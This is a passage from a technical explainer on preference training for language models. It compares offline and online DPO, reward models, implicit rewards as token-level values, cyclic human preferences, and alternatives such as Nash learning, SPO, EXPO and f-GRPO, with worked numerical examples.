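Two further experiments were designed to remove online DPO's advantage over offline DPO. In the first, the policy had to write summaries of only two words, which makes writing almost as simple as judging. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by at most about one percentage point over 6,000 posts, too little to distinguish from chance. In the second, the reward was the word overlap between a summary and a particular human-written one. Computing this reward requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy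 it. Online DPO brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO brought a slight one.

Both results match the prediction, but they could have other explanations. At a temperature of 0.1, 25 two-word summaries of the same post are probably very similar, so the reward model has little to choose between. In the overlap experiment, a reward model without access to the human summary may be inaccurate, in which case it wouldn't help the policy whether or not the prediction is right. A test that held the variety of samples and the accuracy of the reward model constant would be more convincing.

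If the account is right, offline DPO should also catch up given enough data. When the researchers trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the pairs, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points and was not closing even at the full dataset. They suggest that 92,900 pairs are far too few to determine a good policy directly. They may be right, but in that case the experiment didn't use enough data to test the prediction.

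The evidence comes from one family of small models and mostly one task. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger advantage on long tasks that need planning, such as extended conversations and work by software agents, but they did not test any.

### Why implicit rewards are worse judges

DPO's implicit reward can be used to score responses with log-ratios, but it is usually less accurate than a separate reward model. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, preference models reached between 70% and 90% accuracy on their training data, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70%. Part of this gap may arise because the preference models take both responses as input together, whereas a policy scores each one separately.

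Swamy and colleagues made a closer comparison. They fitted three kinds of reward to the same pairs, all starting from the same model:

- an ordinary reward model with one score per response;
- a score made by adding up the policy's token log-probabilities, without a reference model;
- DPO's implicit reward, which uses log-ratios to the reference model.

The ordinary reward model predicted held-out preferences best, and DPO's implicit reward did worst. The order was the same when each was used to pick the best of many new summaries. Building the score from separate tokens therefore reduces accuracy, and adding the reference model reduces it further. Swamy and colleagues also cite Lin and colleagues (2024), who found that the implicit reward generalises less well to unfamiliar data.

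A token-level score is harder to learn because it has to account for everything that might come next, as Shi and colleagues also argued. Swamy and colleagues describe it as a Q-function, which in reinforcement learning estimates the value of taking an action now and continuing well afterwards. Computing these values from a reward means solving a reinforcement learning problem, and DPO has to learn the solution directly from the preference pairs.

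*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* makes a similar argument and reports that the DPO objective takes more model capacity to fit. It also attributes inefficient learning to the large vocabulary, most of which consists of rare tokens. To address this, it leaves out the log-softmax, the step that turns a network's raw outputs into log-probabilities, so the network can raise one token's score without lowering the others. This makes the implicit reward better at judging responses, but the resulting score is no longer the log-ratio from which DPO derives its policy.

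The difficulty of writing good responses can't be the whole explanation. An implicit reward can rank two responses correctly while the policy remains more likely to write the worse one, as can happen when the reference model misranks the pair, so a model can rank recorded pairs well without being able to write good responses.

An implicit reward may also be a worse judge than an ordinary reward model because of how it is computed, even on tasks where writing is no harder than judging. An ordinary reward model reads the whole response and scores the network's final internal representation, which may be similar for two answers that have the same meaning but different wording. The implicit reward adds up the log-ratios of the specific tokens in the response, so training can raise the score of one wording without raising that of a paraphrase. Training can even favour an answer with the opposite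 meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

### Choosing a procedure

Offline DPO makes sense when the pairs come from the starting policy or a similar model and the policy already writes good responses fairly often. The narrow summarisation dataset and the average-length task both met these conditions, and online training from the starting model had little or no advantage on either. Offline DPO is also a good first stage when computing power is limited. Given the results of Ivison and colleagues, a developer with poor preference data should usually improve the data before adding a reward model.

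Online DPO with a reward model is more attractive when the recorded pairs come from very different models, when good responses are rare under the starting policy, or when many useful prompts have no labels. Experiments by Swamy and colleagues suggest that even one round can help after offline DPO, and that the reward model can be smaller than the policy.

A developer can use a small test to check whether a reward model has anything to add. The current policy writes perhaps 16 answers to each of several hundred prompts, the reward model picks one answer per prompt, and people or a trusted judge compare it with an ordinary answer. If the picks aren't clearly better, training on the reward model's labels is unlikely to help. A good result is encouraging but doesn't guarantee a large improvement. The 70-billion-parameter reward model did very well on this kind of test but improved the trained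 policy only slightly.

The reward model also needs checking during training. Tang and colleagues found that its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the recorded pairs. New human labels on the policy's latest answers can be used to detect this drop and to retrain the reward model.

For code, mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, the programming results of Xu and colleagues are evidence for using reinforcement learning on the outcome of each check rather than turning the outcomes into preference pairs. Their iterated DPO runs did worse than plain fine-tuning at every model size. One likely reason is that the policy often produced no correct program for a problem. In those cases Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response, and it may have been very unlike the policy's own code.

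PPO also has difficulty with problems that the policy always fails, because every attempt gets the same reward and the policy learns little about what to change. It needs a starting model that succeeds at least occasionally. Preference training can help provide one, as it seems to have done for Olmo 3.

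## In what sense the methods still maximise reward

The original DPO paper has the subtitle *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, which suggests that reward is still present, hidden in the policy. The idea that direct alignment methods still maximise reward can mean four different things:

- The loss comes from an objective that maximises reward.
- The trained policy is optimal for its own implicit reward.
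- The language model acts as a value function, which estimates the reward still to come after each token.
- A single score per response explains people's preferences.

The claims about the implicit reward and the value function hold for nearly any language model, however it was trained. Only the claim about a single score is substantive, because people's choices can contradict it.

### The origin of the loss

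The DPO loss, the IPO loss and the hinge form of SLiC-HF all follow from the KL-penalised reward objective. SimPO, ORPO and KTO have no such derivation. SimPO and the preference term of ORPO still did about as well as DPO in the comparisons by Gorbatovski and colleagues, so a loss can work well without being derived from that objective.

The derivation doesn't guarantee much about a real run either. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that the derivation assumes an unrestricted search for the best policy, whereas developers limit the search by stopping training early and using weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero. These limits matter most when each prompt has one pair with one label, the case that motivated IPO. The KL penalty then has no effect at the minimum of the DPO loss, so if the policy stays close to the reference model,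 it does so because of the limits on training.

### Every policy maximises its own implicit reward

The derivation of DPO used the fact that a policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. A two-line proof shows how general that fact is. With the implicit reward of any policy $\pi$ as the reward to maximise, the penalised objective for another policy $\pi'$ is

$$J(\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi'(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$
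$$=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)\;\le\;0$$

The value is zero only when $\pi'=\pi$, so $\pi$ is the best policy for its own implicit reward.

The proof assumes only that the reference model gives some probability to every response that $\pi$ can produce. It doesn't depend on preferences or training, so the result holds for a policy trained with PPO, with SimPO, by imitation, or with DPO on reversed labels.

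In the three-response example, A, B and C have rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Consider a policy that gives C, the worst response, 80% of the time, and A and B 10% each. At $\beta=1$ its implicit rewards are −1.61, −1.10 and 1.39, and it is the optimal policy for those rewards under the KL penalty. Its average true reward is 0.3, compared with 1.1 for the reference model.

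The implicit reward also depends on the reference model. With a uniform reference model, the same policy has equal implicit rewards for A and B, although B's was higher with the earlier reference model. A policy alone therefore doesn't determine which reward it maximises. A DPO run fixes the reference model and $\beta$, but the resulting implicit reward is informative only if it predicts people's choices. In the tests on held-out comparisons described earlier, it predicted those choices less well than a separate reward model did.

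*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) states that DPO "does not train a policy to maximize reward". DPO changes the reward during training, and the policy is optimal for the current reward at every step, whereas reinforcement learning holds the reward fixed and moves the policy towards the optimum for that reward. There is therefore no reason to expect the policy's implied values to rise steadily during DPO training as they would in reinforcement learning.

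### Token probabilities as values

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as one action, whereas PPO works token by token. Rafailov and colleagues repeat the derivation for tokens. The state $s$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action $a$ is the next token, and each token can earn a reward $r(s,a)$. The value $V(s)$ is the most penalised reward that a policy can still expect from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the corresponding quantity for choosing token $a$ next. With $s'$ for the state after that token, the optimal values satisfy

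$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)+V(s')$$
$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}$$

and $V$ is zero once the response has ended.

A language model computes a number, called a logit, for every possible next token, then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities. The formula for $\pi^*$ does the same with $Q/\beta$ in place of the logits. As with the implicit reward, one can therefore take any language model, read its logits as optimal values, and solve the first equation for the reward that makes them optimal. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, each set of values corresponds to exactly one reward, but they note that this reward may not be well behaved.

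Combining the equations gives the log-ratio of a single token:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)$$

A token's advantage is the reward it earns plus the change in value, where value is the future reward the policy can expect. When the advantages are summed over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. Both responses in a pair share that prompt, so its value cancels too, and the result is the ordinary DPO loss.

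A two-token example shows how the log-ratio spreads a reward across the tokens of a response. The first token is X or Y and the second is 1 or 2. The reference model gives each option a probability of 0.5, $\beta$ is 1, and only finished responses receive a reward.

| Response | Reward | Log-ratio of first token | Log-ratio of second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
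| X2 | 0 | 0.19 | −1.43 | −1.24 |
| Y1 | 1 | −0.24 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Y2 | 1 | −0.24 | 0 | −0.24 |

Under the reference model, the average reward is 1 after either first token. X still has a positive log-ratio because the best response remains available after it, and the optimal policy can choose that response. A model can learn this from labels on whole responses, given enough comparisons. But the labels can't be used to tell which token people thought made a response good, because moving reward between tokens without changing any response's total changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

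Rafailov and colleagues looked for this spreading of credit in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on Reddit summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing an offer of 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management one. The token log-ratios changed at the two errors and hardly anywhere else. This is encouraging, but they present it as a qualitative observation that needs testing on a larger scale.

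They also tested a consequence for search. If log-probabilities contain the value of what comes next, then searching for the most probable response also means searching for one with a high penalised reward. Beam search looks for probable responses by extending several candidate texts in parallel. With five candidates, DPO models won 10 to 15% more comparisons with the preferred human summaries. With more candidates, the answers became much longer and the win rate fell, which resembles the over-optimisation seen during training. Both results fit the theory, but beam search can also improve a model that has had no preference training, so the gain alone doesn't show that DPO taught the model accurate values.

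### Regret in place of reward

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses a different account of what people judge when they compare two short recordings of behaviour, such as a robot arm moving an object. The usual model predicts that people prefer the recording that collects more reward. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal three steps away, and each step of delay reduces the reward's value by a tenth. One recording shows a step towards the goal and the other a step away from it. Neither step earns a reward, so the usual model predicts an even split, although most people would presumably prefer the step towards the goal.

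Regret, the value lost by not acting optimally, captures the difference. After the step towards the goal, the robot can still arrive on the third step, which is worth 0.81, so the regret is zero. After the step away, it can arrive on the fifth step at the earliest, which is worth 0.656, so the regret is 0.154.

The method assumes that people prefer the recording with less regret. In reinforcement learning with a bonus of weight $\alpha$ for varied behaviour, the regret of an action is exactly $-\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss for the policy alone:

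$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{+}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)-\sum_{-}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\Big]$$

The sums run over the preferred and dispreferred recordings, and $\gamma$ is the discount for delay, 0.9 in the robot example. The two recordings can start from different situations because, unlike in DPO, no unknown term has to cancel.

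Hejna and colleagues prove two guarantees of very different strength. If people's choices follow regret under some true reward, and the data are unlimited, the method finds the optimal policy for that reward. Whatever the data, it learns the optimal policy for some reward function. The second guarantee follows from the short proof given above for implicit rewards, with $\alpha\log\pi$ as the reward, and it also holds for an untrained policy.

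For two complete answers to the same prompt, reward and regret predict the same choices. An answer's regret here is the value of the prompt minus the answer's total reward, and the value of the prompt is the same for both answers. DPO therefore doesn't need to assume whether people judge answers by reward or by regret.

On simulated manipulation tasks, contrastive preference learning matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters. With denser preference data, it did better on five of six tasks. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) adds a reference policy and labels marking each recording as safe or unsafe. It describes the result as a "reward-maximizing safe policy", although the method fits no reward model. The best support for that description is the finding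 that its policies earned high rewards and outperformed methods with access to the true rewards and safety costs.

### A cycle that no score can explain

Suppose people comparing three answers to a prompt prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. No scoring of the answers can explain these choices, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

If people compare each pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. Raising A's score would improve the fit to the comparisons with B but worsen the fit to those with C by as much. The fitted model predicts an even split for every pair, with a loss of 0.693, whereas a model that predicted the true percentages would have a loss of 0.611.

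Only the reference model has equal implicit rewards for all responses. DPO therefore leaves the model unchanged at any $\beta$, and so does the two-stage procedure. A developer looking at the loss curve could easily mistake a clear pattern of preferences for noise.

The outcome is worse if nobody compares C with A. The scores then fit the remaining comparisons perfectly, with A ahead of B by $\log(0.7/0.3)=0.847$ and B ahead of C by the same amount. They imply that A beats C 84.5% of the time, but the true figure is 30%. The loss on the recorded pairs is 0.611, the lowest possible, so more comparisons of A with B and B with C wouldn't reveal the error. The table shows the result for a uniform reference model and $\beta=0.1$.

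| Relative number of comparisons: A–B, B–C, C–A | Predicted rate at which A beats C | Policy's probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 50% | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 60% | 0.869, 0.116, 0.015 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 84.5% | 0.9998, 0.0002, 0.0000 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 30% | 0.0000, 0.9998, 0.0002 |

The answer that wins depends on which comparison is missing. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a fitted reward depends on the policy that generated the responses people compared, unless the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly.

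### How disagreement creates cycles

A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member ranks the answers consistently, as in the earlier example of three people with two-to-one majorities. Munos and colleagues give a version with three equally large groups. The first always chooses A over B, the second B over C, and the third C over A. Each group splits evenly on the other two pairs. A then beats B with probability $\tfrac13+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac23$, and B beats C and C beats A with the same probability.

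Small changes in who does the labelling can then change which answer scores highest. The highest score goes to B when the group that prefers A to B is slightly smaller than the others, and to A when it is slightly larger. Munos and colleagues point out that, without a KL penalty, the reward-maximising policy switches from always answering B to always answering A as that group grows. The penalty makes the switch more gradual. With groups of 31.3%, 34.3% and 34.3%, a uniform reference model and $\beta=0.1$, DPO gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.27, 0.40 and 0.33.

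Consistent rankings can produce a cycle, but its three percentages can't add up to more than 200%, an average of two-thirds each, because any single ranking of three answers agrees with at most two of the cycle's three steps. The 70% cycle adds up to 210%, so it requires something more, such as some people whose own choices are circular, or different people judging different pairs.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the assumption of consistent ordering a decisive disadvantage of models such as Bradley–Terry. This judgement seems too strong without evidence of how common cycles are in language-model data. In the tests described earlier, Chen and colleagues created the cyclic preferences artificially. Disagreement can also cause problems without a cycle. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues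 (2024) describe two options that each appeal to half the population. A small error in the fitted scores can make a policy choose one of them almost every time, which leaves half the people dissatisfied.

### Nash learning and self-play

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts how often people would prefer one to the other. It doesn't have to give each response a score, so it can represent a cycle. The goal is then a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

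$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Because the game is symmetric, the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy. In the 70% cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time. A policy that always answers A would lose 70% of its comparisons with one that always answers C.

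In practice the method also has a KL penalty, here with weight $\tau$. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, write the condition for the penalised equilibrium as

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi)/\tau}$$

A Nash policy has the same form as the optimal policy from which DPO is derived, with a response's win rate against the policy itself in place of the reward. It therefore still maximises a reward in a limited sense, but that reward changes whenever the policy does.

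The same formula shows how close some direct losses come to this goal. IPO maximises the win rate against a fixed source of responses. Calandriello and colleagues prove that if the current policy supplies both responses in every pair and a preference model labels them, IPO's solution becomes the penalised Nash equilibrium. Online DPO's solution generally isn't this equilibrium. With only two possible responses, the two coincide only when people are evenly split between the responses. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the optimum of the two-stage procedure is also a solution of online DPO.

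A policy that learns by playing against itself can circle around the equilibrium without settling. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead compares the policy's responses with those of a mixture of the policy and the reference model. They prove that the policy itself then converges, and that its divergence from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. Some older methods also guarantee this, but others guarantee convergence only for the average of all past policies, which for language models would require storing many large networks.

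In a summarisation test judged by the PaLM 2 language model, Nash-MD with a small share of the reference model in the mixture won 59.8% of comparisons with a two-stage baseline. Pure self-play won 48.9%, and training only against the fine-tuned model won 14.8%. Munos and colleagues say the test isn't meant to show that their approach is superior, because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality.

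They also show that maximising reward and maximising wins can favour different policies even when the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly. Suppose three responses have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and the policy must make the first response twice as probable as the second. The policy with the highest average reward, 0.73, mixes the first two responses and never gives the third. A policy that always gives the third averages only 0.69, but it wins 50.5% of comparisons with that mixture. An occasional response with a very high score raises the average reward more than the win rate.

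Swamy and colleagues look for the same equilibrium, which they call the minimax winner, with a simpler method called self-play preference optimisation (SPO). The policy generates several responses, a preference model or person compares them, and each response's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy. Because the game is symmetric, one policy can play both sides, and its average over training approaches the equilibrium.

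In a test with three options and three internally consistent groups, SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly for many different group sizes. Training with a continually updated reward model led the policy to settle on a single option. On simulated control tasks with a true reward, SPO matched or beat the reward model. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, SPO did noticeably worse in some environments, because a fitted reward model averages out errors that SPO passes straight to the policy. The researchers did not test SPO on language models, where it would need at least two responses to every prompt.

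A preference model still needs suitable data. If nobody has compared C with A, the model must predict the result from similar pairs. It can correctly predict that C is preferred, whereas a single score must put A ahead of C, but the recorded comparisons don't guarantee this prediction.

### Explicit preference optimisation

Explicit preference optimisation (EXPO), the method of Hu and colleagues, drops the implicit reward and the derivation from the two-stage objective but keeps the Bradley–Terry model. Its target is the policy whose own probabilities match people's choices:

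$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)+\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}$$

One version of the loss adds a preference term to a penalty for drifting from the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EXPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The penalty uses samples from the reference model, so training doesn't require sampling from the policy. Another version uses a squared error to move the policy's predicted preferences towards a weighted average of people's preferences and those implied by the reference model.

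Hu and colleagues make two criticisms of DPO and similar losses. First, as the KL penalty weakens, DPO's optimum approaches always giving the best response, while EXPO's approaches the target policy, which keeps some variety. Second, DPO changes the response probabilities on prompts where the reference model already matches the target. In the running example, the target probabilities of A, B and C are 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. If the reference model already has these probabilities, DPO at $\beta=1$ changes them to 0.117, 0.867 and 0.016.

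Producing more of B, the best answer, is an advantage if the developer wants the highest reward, but a fault if they want the policy to reflect the spread of human choices. The target policy can also be described in terms of reward, as the one that maximises the average score plus a bonus for varied answers. It is the policy that DPO would reach at $\beta=1$ with a uniform reference model.

In a test with three responses and almost no penalty, EXPO recovered the target probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while DPO and IPO put all the probability on the top response. In tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on a public dialogue dataset and film reviews, both versions of EXPO had higher win rates than DPO and IPO. GPT-4 judged the dialogue.

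The table shows what each objective would do with the 70% cycle if people compared all pairs equally often and the reference model gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Method | Needs one score per response to explain the choices? | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| DPO or the two-stage procedure, any $\beta$ | Yes | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| EXPO, almost no penalty | Yes | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
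| Nash learning, $\tau=0.1$ | No | 0.45, 0.24, 0.31 |
| SPO | No | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, averaged over training |

EXPO gives the same result as SPO here only because equal scores imply equal probabilities. Without the comparisons between C and A, EXPO would rank A first, as DPO does, and give it a probability of 0.62. Nash learning makes C more probable because C beats A, the reference model's most common answer.

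### Reinforcement learning with a direct loss

The methods so far move away from reward, but the form of a direct loss can also be used for reinforcement learning. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work that interprets direct losses as estimates of a divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. In preference training, these are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses, and the loss is lowest when the policy's implicit reward best separates them.

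f-GRPO uses scores from a program or a reward model instead of preference labels. It samples a group of responses to a prompt and treats those scoring above the group's average as preferred and those below it as rejected. The update raises the implicit rewards of the preferred responses and lowers those of the rejected ones, with extra weight on extreme scores. A hybrid, f-HAL, adds this loss to an ordinary direct loss on recorded preferences, and a single number sets the balance between them.

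This family maximises reward in a stronger sense than self-optimality, because the reward comes from outside the policy. Haldar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited samples and exact optimisation in each round, f-GRPO achieves a higher average reward than the reference model. For suitable choices of divergence, the average keeps rising until the policy gives only the highest-scoring responses. In the running example, the reference model's average reward is 1.1 and only B scores higher, so one exact round puts all the probability on B. The KL penalty therefore has no effect on the limit, and f-GRPO does not optimise the same objective as DPO.

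The guarantee for the hybrid also requires the scores to agree in direction with people's preferences. In experiments, f-GRPO improved on GRPO in mathematical reasoning. In safety training, the hybrid reduced exploitation of an imperfect reward model, with the recorded preferences serving as an anchor.

### Whether dropping the reward model changes what is learned

On one view, DPO is just another way to compute the same result. Calandriello and colleagues call it mathematically equivalent to the two-stage procedure, because with unlimited data both have the same optimal policy. The 70% cycle supports this view. A separate reward model would assign the same equal scores, or produce the same spurious ranking when a comparison is missing, because both procedures use the Bradley–Terry model.

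Calandriello and colleagues also express the opposite view, repeating the warning by Azar and colleagues that DPO loses the regularisation a separate reward model provides. The summarisation experiments described earlier also support this view, since reward models and policies learned different things from the same pairs.

The two views differ most over the size of the rewards. Lamparth and colleagues note that two reward models can order every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies. In the running example with $\beta=1$, doubling all three rewards leaves the ranking unchanged but raises B's probability from 0.587 to 0.808. Exact preference percentages would determine the size of the rewards, and both procedures would give the same result. With one label per pair, the percentages have to be estimated by averaging over similar examples, and a reward model and a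 policy can average differently.
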